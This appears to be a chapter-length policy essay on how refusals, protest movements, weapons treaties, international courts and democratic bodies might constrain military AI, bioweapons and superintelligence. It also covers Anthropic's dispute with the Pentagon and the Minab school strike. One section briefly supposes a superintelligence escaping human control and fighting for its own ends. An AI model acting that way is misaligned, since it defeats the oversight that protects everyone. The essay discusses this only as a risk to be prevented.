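Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared a German bomb. He later said he was shocked that March to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late in the year that Germany had abandoned its attempt, he asked to leave. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he showed them that much of it was false. They let him go on Christmas Eve, on the condition that he not tell his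 colleagues why.

Rotblat's departure did not slow the project, and because he kept silent about it, nobody could follow his example. He wrote in 1985 that some colleagues had stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan or worried about their careers. He had far more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

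In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in drone footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles promising not to build AI for weapons.

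The protest changed Google for a few years but did not stop Maven, because other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025 and won one of the Pentagon's $200 million contracts five months later. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that its publisher, The Intercept, sued to obtain, and describes the relationship between the military and the four companies as intimate.

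Refusal is less likely to stop a project when several suppliers can do the same work. Suppose five companies could each build a system, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%. Refusal works better if few people have the necessary skill, or if those who refuse first persuade the rest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The company does not oppose military work in general. It has supplied American forces since June 2024, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses he is proud of.

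Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) objects to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's models are too unreliable, and to mass surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. More reliable models would remove the first objection. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic wanted proper oversight of such weapons but had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable, an offer that would alarm a committed anti-militarist.

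In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, a label that Anthropic says the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already made its own deal, within hours of the government's first announcement against Anthropic.

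Anthropic sued in March and has since won one case and lost another. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising its views. Lin's order permanently blocks the measures Anthropic challenged, but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington decided a narrower case the other way, ruling two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court found Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once prevented tasks that government users wanted. Anthropic had said in February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected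 a single mission. Both statements could be true, because Claude has restrictions beyond those two.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the dispute remains unresolved. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

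Meanwhile the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast move to other companies' models, some of them adapted for military use. Anthropic's refusal has therefore done little to limit what the Pentagon can do with AI. Anthropic's lawsuits could have a larger effect, because a company may refuse if it risks only one contract but probably won't if it also risks its other customers.

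### Maven and the strike on Minab

Maven has grown from a tool for watching drone footage into a system that helps American forces choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

On the first day of that war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. About 120 of the dead were children. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error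 to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

AI's part in the strike is less certain, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays this account, but its headline goes further than the officials did.

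Palantir, which supplies the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. In June Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). He also said a person makes the final decision in such attacks. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made that decision at Minab.

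Armies can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on databases that did not show its new address. AI lets an army attack many more places in a day, which leaves less time to check each one. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would fill 125 eight-hour shifts, so an army that has cut its staff and wants to strike them all within a day will probably check less thoroughly.

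Anthropic's limits would not have prevented the strike if Amodei and Petraeus are right that people make the final decisions. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover an officer who approves a machine's recommendation without enough time or information to question it. Such approval would be far more dangerous if the machine were advising a president on whether a nuclear attack was under way.

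### The nuclear freeze

Mass campaigns try to change what governments want to buy, so they do not depend on persuading every supplier to refuse. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and that each verify the other's compliance. Because it bound both sides, her plan avoided the objection to one-sided restraint, and it was simple enough to put to voters as a ballot question.

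On 12 June 1982 as many as a million people joined a march and rally in New York. Ten states voted on a nuclear freeze that year, and nine approved it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of a freeze by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the idea. President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won 49 of the 50 states in the 1984 election, and the freeze never became policy.

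The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the world's movements against nuclear weapons, still credits the protesters with a large effect. Early in Reagan's presidency, some members of his administration talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. In April 1982, as support for the freeze grew, Reagan began to say that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner interviewed former officials who remembered the movement as a serious threat to their plans for new weapons. He argues that public pressure in the United States and Europe pushed Reagan into arms talks sooner than he wanted and helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that disarmament was possible.

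In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces the influence of smaller networks of scientists and doctors, including Pugwash, on several Soviet decisions, among them Gorbachev's pause in nuclear tests. Soviet scientists also drew on American colleagues' arguments to convince Gorbachev that he could counter Reagan's proposed missile defences cheaply. That made it easier for him to sign the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles while the American project continued.

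Evangelista found that American activists could easily reach officials and members of Congress, but had trouble turning access into policy because so many people could block a change. Soviet scientists had few ways to reach the leadership, but once the leader listened to one of them, policy could change quickly. This may be relevant to China, where a few trusted scientists could matter more than any public campaign.

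Admirers of Reagan give the credit to his military build-up. NATO put new missiles in Europe in 1983 despite enormous protests, and four years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all missiles of that kind. The freeze movement had shrunk by then, and a different Soviet leader might have refused to make concessions whatever the protesters did. Wittner's evidence of the protesters' influence is stronger for what Reagan said and when he agreed to negotiate than for how many weapons he bought. Even so, a government that feels it has to negotiate is better prepared to do so when the other side is willing.

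### Landmines and autonomous weapons

Campaigners can also ask states to ban a single class of weapon. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. CCW members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed on tighter restrictions on mines, but not a ban.

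That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting every willing government to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The negotiators allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote and rejected an American request for an exception for Korea. In Ottawa, 122 states signed the ban.

The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty worked better than one might expect without them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped. Recorded annual deaths and injuries from mines and similar explosives fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, but have since risen again. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia, and their governments concluded that it was too dangerous to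 give up a weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

The talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the same convention and met the same obstacle. At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, many states wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement and finish by 2028. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the week, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 members, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

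*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Russia held up the agenda on Monday, and by Thursday evening all the operative parts of the text were in dispute. By Friday afternoon the proposed agreement had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

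At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates considered a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all of this wording, and by half past three the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions and restrictions. The final text commits them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but doesn't settle what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding. Because the text requires consensus, Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules.

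Supporters could now follow Axworthy's example and negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. But mines were an old weapon of limited value to rich armies, and photographs of injured children made the harm obvious. Armies expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, and campaigners are trying to ban them before most people have seen one. Mines are also easier to define and count. A software update may turn a drone that needs a person's approval to fire into a fully autonomous one, and an inspector couldn't see the change from outside.

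A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage exports and make the weapons less respectable. It would do less to reduce the greatest danger, that large opposing forces start fighting each other faster than their commanders can intervene. Reducing that danger requires the United States, Russia and China to agree on more than the vague promises Trump and Xi exchanged that same week.

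### A universal peace treaty

The most ambitious anti-militarist proposal would ban war between states. In 2022 the researchers Elias Carayannis and John Draper argued that a peace treaty could reduce the danger from a militarised superintelligence. They feared that a state might use a superintelligence in a war to dominate the world, or that the system might escape control and fight for its own ends. They thought military development made the second more likely, because politicians who changed a peaceful system's aims to suit one country might make it hostile or incoherent.

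Under Carayannis and Draper's Universal Global Peace Treaty, members would promise never to declare or wage war on each other, including with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI. They would take complaints to the United Nations, record deaths from armed conflict and teach about the treaty in schools. An optional protocol would commit members to settle civil wars through negotiation. Carayannis and Draper suggest that the treaty take effect after 40 states ratify it. They also drafted a separate convention that would ban AI cyberweapons and any weapon based on AGI or superintelligence.

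They expect the treaty to work in three ways. Signing and keeping it would reassure rivals, making a nuclear state less likely to attack a country that seemed close to building a superintelligence. Other countries would unite against a state that broke the treaty. And the superintelligence itself might take the treaty as evidence that humanity wants peace, and so resist an order to fight.

Carayannis and Draper draw on Giovanni Mantilla's study of American and British archives to explain why states might keep such a promise. The archives date from the time of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which set rules for the treatment of prisoners and civilians in war. Mantilla found that officials in both countries weighed their own military interests but also worried about how staying out would look. Carayannis and Draper think a peace treaty could use the same mixture of self-interest and social pressure,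 provided its terms were not too demanding.

They hope the treaty would gradually reduce the risk, but do not claim it would remove the danger. They expect some states to stay out, accept that a single rogue state could defeat the plan, and say the treaty might not stop a determined government from using a superintelligence in war.

Past treaties give reasons to doubt even that. In 1928 Germany, Italy and Japan were among the first states to sign a pact renouncing war, but all three had started major wars within eleven years. The United Nations Charter already forbids states to attack each other. The proposed ban on superintelligence weapons is modeled on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

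The hope that a superintelligence would respect the treaty is weaker still. As with Hibbard's happiness rule, a system that understood the text perfectly might not care about it. If engineers knew how to make a system care about peace, they would not need a treaty to persuade it. The treaty could more plausibly reassure frightened governments, but a government that fears a surprise attack would probably be more reassured if its rival also admitted inspectors or took some missiles off alert.

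## International courts and criminal liability for dangerous technology

A peace treaty or a weapons ban leaves open who decides whether a government has broken it, and whether anyone is punished. A tribunal could settle what the law requires, so that a government can't decide for itself whether its conduct is legal. The threat of prison might make officials less willing to order something dangerous. A tribunal can also collect and publish evidence, which is useful to victims and historians even when nobody goes to jail.

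The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states and gives legal advice to United Nations bodies. The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals. Private citizens have also set up people's tribunals, which have no legal power but can take up cases that official courts cannot or will not hear.

### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) lists its answers and how each judge voted. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no treaty or custom that bans these weapons outright. All the judges agreed that any use would have to obey the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish civilians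 from soldiers.

The fourteen judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, broke the tie. His side held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would "generally" be illegal, but it could not say whether this would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's survival. However, three of the seven judges who voted no had already voted that nuclear weapons are banned completely, so at least ten of the fourteen thought their use was generally illegal.

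The exception leaves open the use of nuclear weapons in self-defence when a state's survival is at stake, which is the reason nuclear states most often give for having them. A legal commentary, *The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases*, considers the result consistent with what the United States had argued. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Legality of Nuclear Weapons* concludes that this one has had little impact. But the judges also held unanimously that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations, a duty the Marshall Islands tried to enforce in 2014.

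### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* recounts that on 24 April 2014 the islands' government filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. According to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017), the government asked the court to declare that these states had broken their duty to disarm and to order them to take all steps necessary to comply within a year.

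The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted its jurisdiction in advance, but the other six states had not, so the cases against them did not proceed. On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three cases without considering disarmament. They found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because it had not made its complaint clear enough for the three governments to know about it. Two months before filing, it had told a conference in Mexico that nuclear states were failing in their duties, but the judges thought this too general. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

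Alvarez-Jimenez's *A Recent Nuclear Weapons Fiasco by the International Court of Justice* accuses the judges of yielding to the nuclear states. A diplomatic letter and a new application would easily have fixed the defect the judges found. But in February 2017 Britain changed the terms of its consent to the court's jurisdiction. It now accepts a case about nuclear weapons only if the other four recognised nuclear powers accept it too.

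### A duty to prevent serious harm

The ICJ's opinion on climate change may prove more useful against dangerous technology than its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges delivered the climate opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025, according to UNRIC's *Climate*. They held that every state has a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, including outside its borders. This duty is part of customary law, which binds states through accepted practice even without a treaty. To support this, the judges cited a sentence from the nuclear opinion.

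The full text, published by the United Nations, makes this a duty to take care. A state breaks it by failing to take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. These measures include regulating private companies, assessing a project's risks in advance, and notifying and consulting other countries the project may affect. The duty requires more of a state "the higher the probability and the seriousness of possible harm", and scientific uncertainty is no excuse for waiting. It also applies before any harm has happened, so a government that let a laboratory engineer contagious viruses behind faulty air filters would probably already be breaking it.

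The duty fits AI less well. An AI system that attacked hospitals' computers abroad would not be harming the environment in the ordinary sense. Lawyers would need to rely on a broader rule from a 1949 case about mines that killed dozens of British sailors off the coast of Albania. Under that rule, a state must not knowingly let people use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. In the climate opinion, the judges also treated the danger as beyond dispute because scientists have documented it in great detail. Scientists have not reached similar agreement about the danger of superintelligence, although the opinion does require states to respond to plausible signs of risk.

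### What the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has had jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes since July 2002, and over aggression since 2018. It can usually act if the crime took place in a member state, if the suspect is a citizen of one, or if the United Nations Security Council refers the situation to it. It takes a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to handle the case properly. Heads of state have no immunity under its statute. About 120 states are members, but the United States, Russia, China and India are not.

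The ICC's prosecutor normally has to prove intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to do the act, and must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted such knowledge as something close to certainty. Knowingly taking a serious risk, which many national laws punish as recklessness, is not enough.

### An escaped virus in court

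Suppose a defence minister secretly orders a laboratory to develop a contagious virus as a weapon. Advisers warn of a one-in-fifty chance that it will escape. The virus escapes and kills two million people, most of them in other countries.

The victims' governments would have a strong argument at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) if the minister's country belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention has no clause that sends disputes to the ICJ, so the minister's government could refuse to let the court hear the case. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Even if the victims' governments won, they would have to ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, and a permanent member could veto that, as the United States did after losing a case to Nicaragua in 1986.

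The ICC might have jurisdiction even if the minister's country had never joined. In 2019 its judges approved an investigation into the expulsion of the Rohingya people from Myanmar, which is not a member, because the victims had fled into Bangladesh, which is. Deaths in a member state might be enough for the same reason. The case would fail because the minister's conduct does not match any of the crimes:

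| Crime | What the prosecutor must prove | Why the escape does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group | The minister wanted the virus to stay in the laboratory |
| Crimes against humanity | A widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians | The escape was an accident |
| War crimes | A serious violation of the laws of war, connected to an armed conflict | The country was at peace and nobody used the weapon |
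| Aggression | A leader's part in a state's illegal use of armed force against another state | The government did not use force |

If the minister had ordered the virus's release in a foreign city, the prosecutor could charge the minister with a crime against humanity. The law therefore covers deliberate mass murder but not recklessly risking the same number of lives. The minister's own country could still prosecute, and the convention requires its members to prohibit biological weapons at home. But a government is unlikely to try an official for carrying out its own secret policy. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 was a smaller version of this case, and nobody has stood trial for it.

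If the minister ordered a covert AI system for breaking into foreign networks, and it escaped and shut down hospitals, the prosecutor would have all the same problems. Building the system would not even have been illegal, because no treaty forbids the programme. A commander can be liable for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, but an AI system cannot commit a crime because it is not a person.

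The American strike on the school in Minab illustrates some of these difficulties. If the officers relied on an outdated record and believed they were hitting a military site, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that they meant to attack civilians. Neither Iran nor the United States belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this case, but the United States would be very unlikely to hand anyone over.

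### Making the weapon itself a crime

The case against the minister would be much simpler if developing the virus were an international crime. In 1998 the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group at Harvard and the University of Sussex, published a draft convention that would make it one. Matthew Meselson, who investigated the Sverdlovsk leak, ran the programme with the British chemist Julian Perry Robinson.

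Under the draft, anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires, keeps, transfers or uses biological or chemical weapons commits a crime, and so does anyone who orders it or knowingly gives substantial help. Official rank and superior orders are no defence. A member state that finds a suspect on its territory must prosecute or extradite them, regardless of their nationality or where the crime took place. Treaties against torture and aircraft hijacking already require this.

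In the hypothetical case, the prosecutor would now need to show only that the minister had knowingly ordered a weapon, not that the minister wanted the virus to escape. A trial could also begin before anything leaked. While in office, the minister would probably be immune from other countries' courts, since the ICJ ruled in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is. A retired minister would risk arrest when travelling abroad, and so would the laboratory's scientists, who have no such immunity.

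The draft still allows defensive research, so a court would have to decide what a programme was for. The Americans who built a germ factory in Nevada to study terrorism would have said their purpose was protective, and they would probably have been right. Soviet officials also said that much of their work was protective. A national court might also protect its own side or fail to get the evidence. South Africa tried Wouter Basson, who had run the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological programme, on dozens of charges, including murder and fraud. A judge acquitted him of all the remaining charges in 2002.

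Governments have not adopted the Harvard Sussex draft, but they took a smaller step in December 2017, when the ICC's members added the use of biological weapons to its list of war crimes, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Negotiators had left these weapons off the list in 1998, partly because some countries refused to name them unless nuclear weapons were included too. The amendment applies only to members that accept it, and it does not cover developing or storing a weapon, so the minister in the example could not be prosecuted under it.

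### Judgments that nobody enforced

In 1955 Ryuichi Shimoda and four other Japanese citizens sued their own government over the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They could not realistically sue the United States, and Japan had given up its citizens' claims against the Americans in the 1951 peace treaty. On 7 December 1963 the Tokyo District Court ruled that both bombings had violated international law because they were indiscriminate attacks on undefended cities and had caused unnecessary suffering, much as poison gas does. But the court dismissed the claim because international law gave individuals no right to compensation.

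The court therefore accepted the survivors' argument but ruled against them. The judges said that the government had a duty to help survivors and that it was up to parliament to act. In 1968 Japan passed a law that gave survivors new allowances. The judgment probably contributed to this, though survivors had been campaigning for years. The judgment had no visible effect on any country's nuclear weapons.

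The philosopher Bertrand Russell went further and set up his own tribunal, with Jean-Paul Sartre presiding, to judge the United States' conduct in Vietnam. It met in Sweden and Denmark in 1967. The American government ignored an invitation to defend itself. The tribunal sent investigators to Vietnam, heard victims and former American soldiers, and examined bombs designed to scatter small pellets over a wide area. Its members found the United States guilty of aggression, attacks on civilians and genocide.

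Nearly all of the Russell Tribunal's members had opposed the Vietnam War beforehand, and they did not examine crimes by the communist side. Most of the American press dismissed the result. The evidence was better than the verdict, and included detailed testimony about attacks on civilians, recorded two years before the public learned that American soldiers had massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai. The tribunal also started a tradition of people's tribunals, one of which heard survivors of the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India.

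When a tribunal is biased, people can dismiss even its accurate findings. In 1949 the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen for making and using biological weapons in China. Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda, and the United States had already secretly protected the leading Japanese scientists from prosecution in return for their data. Historians later confirmed much of the evidence. South Africa's truth commission could not convict Wouter Basson, who ran the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme, but its public hearings in 1998 revealed a great deal about the programme. For a covert AI or pathogen project, an inquiry that both sides trust might achieve more than a disputed conviction.

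### Do international courts deter anyone?

The best-known evidence comes from *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (Jo and Simmons, 2016), which covers 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. For each year, Jo and Simmons counted the civilians whom government forces or rebels had killed intentionally. They then compared states that had joined the ICC with those that had not, adjusting for differences such as how democratic a state was and whether it was at war.

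Joining the ICC was associated with about 47% fewer killings of civilians by government forces. One additional investigation, preliminary examination or arrest warrant a year, averaged over three years, was associated with a 43% fall in these killings. The effect of membership was stronger in countries that depended on foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights groups. Jo and Simmons call this social deterrence, because leaders fear losing money and legitimacy as well as going to prison.

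The results for rebels were weaker. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction after another researcher found duplicated data. Their findings on governments did not change, but in the corrected results, a state's membership in the ICC was associated with roughly 70% more killing by rebels. The ICC's actions were still associated with slightly less killing by rebels.

Critics writing for OpenGlobalRights object that governments choose whether to join the ICC. A leader who expects to need massacres to stay in power has a good reason not to join, and Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria did not. If peaceful governments join and violent ones don't, members will kill fewer civilians even if the ICC deters nobody. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by comparing members with similar non-members, but they could not account for leaders' plans, which no database records. The critics also point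 out that killings had often begun to fall before a country joined. In an article for OpenGlobalRights, Jo and Simmons claim only that there is "just enough evidence" to justify supporting the ICC.

Later research suggests that deterrence depends on what a leader stands to lose. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026) examines a government that had responded to a political crisis in 2019 with heavier repression. A step by the ICC's prosecutor in 2020 did little to deter it, because its leaders had already decided to avoid trial by staying in power. Kim (2026), in *Double Bound*, finds that legal pressure can lead rebels to attack more civilians when it closes off their ways out of a war. Prorok, summarising her research in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, finds that the ICC can prolong wars when leaders do not expect punishment at home.

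Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, found less mass violence over time in countries whose citizens had received more and longer sentences from international courts. He thinks this happens mainly because people learn from the sentences what is unacceptable, and only sometimes because the sentences frighten leaders. Fear did play a part in 2002, when the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called together ninety of his commanders to warn them that the ICC might prosecute them.

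All these studies concern killing in wars or political repression, so they offer little direct evidence about laboratories and data centres. Scientists and executives may be easier to deter than warlords, since they like to travel and have careers to protect. But the United States and China do not depend on foreign aid, which removes a source of pressure that Jo and Simmons found important. Jo and Simmons also note that criminologists generally find the likelihood of punishment more important than its severity. Punishment is unlikely when a programme is secret.

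### A crime of endangering humanity, and an AI tribunal

Several proposals would fill the gap that let the minister escape liability. In 2017 the political philosopher Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime called postericide, defined as intentional or reckless conduct capable of causing human extinction. It would cover someone who knowingly took the risk, even if nobody died. In 2024 Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment, to the crimes the ICC can prosecute. Their proposal draws on a 2021 definition that includes reckless acts whose likely damage would clearly exceed the expected benefits. It could cover the escape of a pathogen that devastated wildlife, but probably not an AI system that harmed only people.

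A crime of recklessness requires a threshold of risk, which would be hard to set for advanced AI because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is. The accused must also have known about the danger, so executives who had discussed it would be easier to convict than those who never had. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and a prosecutor could use their signatures to prove that they knew. Companies' lawyers would therefore advise staff not to write about catastrophic risks.

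Lawmakers could punish breaches of specific rules, such as training a model without a required licence or hiding an accident from inspectors. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the training of a model to 10^24 operations. If a state made it a crime to order a larger training run, prosecutors would not have to establish how likely superintelligence was to kill everyone.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, includes an international AI tribunal to settle disputes under a future treaty. Such a tribunal could be especially useful when one country accuses another of building superintelligence and threatens to bomb its data centres. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the attacker judges the evidence first. Independent judges would be more credible, but they would have to work fast. The ICC delivered its first verdict nearly ten years after it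 opened. The ICJ has been much quicker in emergencies. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine asked, but Russia continued the war.

### Great powers, timing and secrecy

The states most likely to build the most dangerous technology are the hardest to bring to court. The United States has imposed sanctions on the ICC's judges and prosecutor, and Russia has issued arrest warrants for the court's officials. The ICC issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, but Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest him when he visited in 2024. An AI tribunal would face the same resistance unless its founders could deny the great powers a veto over punishment, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946.

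An ICC warrant can still lead to arrest after a leader loses power. Rodrigo Duterte withdrew the Philippines from the ICC while he was president, but in 2025, after he had left office, police arrested him in Manila and sent him to The Hague. That prospect may worry a minister who expects to retire one day, but it will not worry a leader who believes superintelligence would keep him in power for good.

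Punishment is also impossible if no court survives the catastrophe. Even for smaller disasters, a law that punishes only the harm does little to deter an official beforehand. In the example, the virus had a one in fifty chance of escaping. If half of such disasters led to a conviction, the minister would face a 1% chance of prison when ordering the programme. If developing the virus were itself a crime, and prosecutors discovered and proved one such programme in five, the chance would be 20%. This is a strong reason to prefer the Harvard Sussex approach over a law that applies only after a disaster.

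However, making the programme a crime gives the people who run it more reason to hide it. Scientists who reported a leak would also be confessing to illegal work. Officials at Sverdlovsk hid the cause of the outbreak even though they faced no serious prospect of an international trial, and fear of one would hardly have made them more honest. Inspectors and protected whistleblowers could make secrecy harder, but they might not act within the few days when a warning would still save lives.

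Courts could reduce this problem by being lenient with people who report dangerous programmes. Competition authorities in many countries spare the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which gives each member a reason to confess before the others. A law on dangerous programmes could similarly protect junior staff who reported them and greatly shorten the sentence of any official who raised the alarm immediately. Some victims would find that unjust, but it would give the next laboratory director who discovers a missing filter a reason to warn hospitals that night.

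## Democratic control through citizen panels, legislatures and public pressure

Democratic control is meant to let the people who would suffer in a catastrophe decide in advance whether anyone may take the risk, whereas courts mostly judge people who have already taken one. Its supporters argue that people exposed to a danger have a right to a say in it, and that giving them a say reduces the danger.

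People's right to decide which risks they accept can conflict with their safety. A town that votes to accept a dangerous laboratory for the jobs exercises that right but becomes less safe. An unelected official who closed the laboratory without consulting residents would make the town safer. The right is also hard to apply to superintelligence, because most of the people superintelligence might harm cannot vote for the US Congress, which regulates American companies.

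### Who defines an existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp defend both claims. They published their argument (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) while working at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied existential risk, so they were criticising their own field. They revised it as a book chapter, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome contains the most well-being, added up over everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people should choose whatever is best for the very distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on these ideas when he defined existential risk. He counts humanity never reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity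 and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

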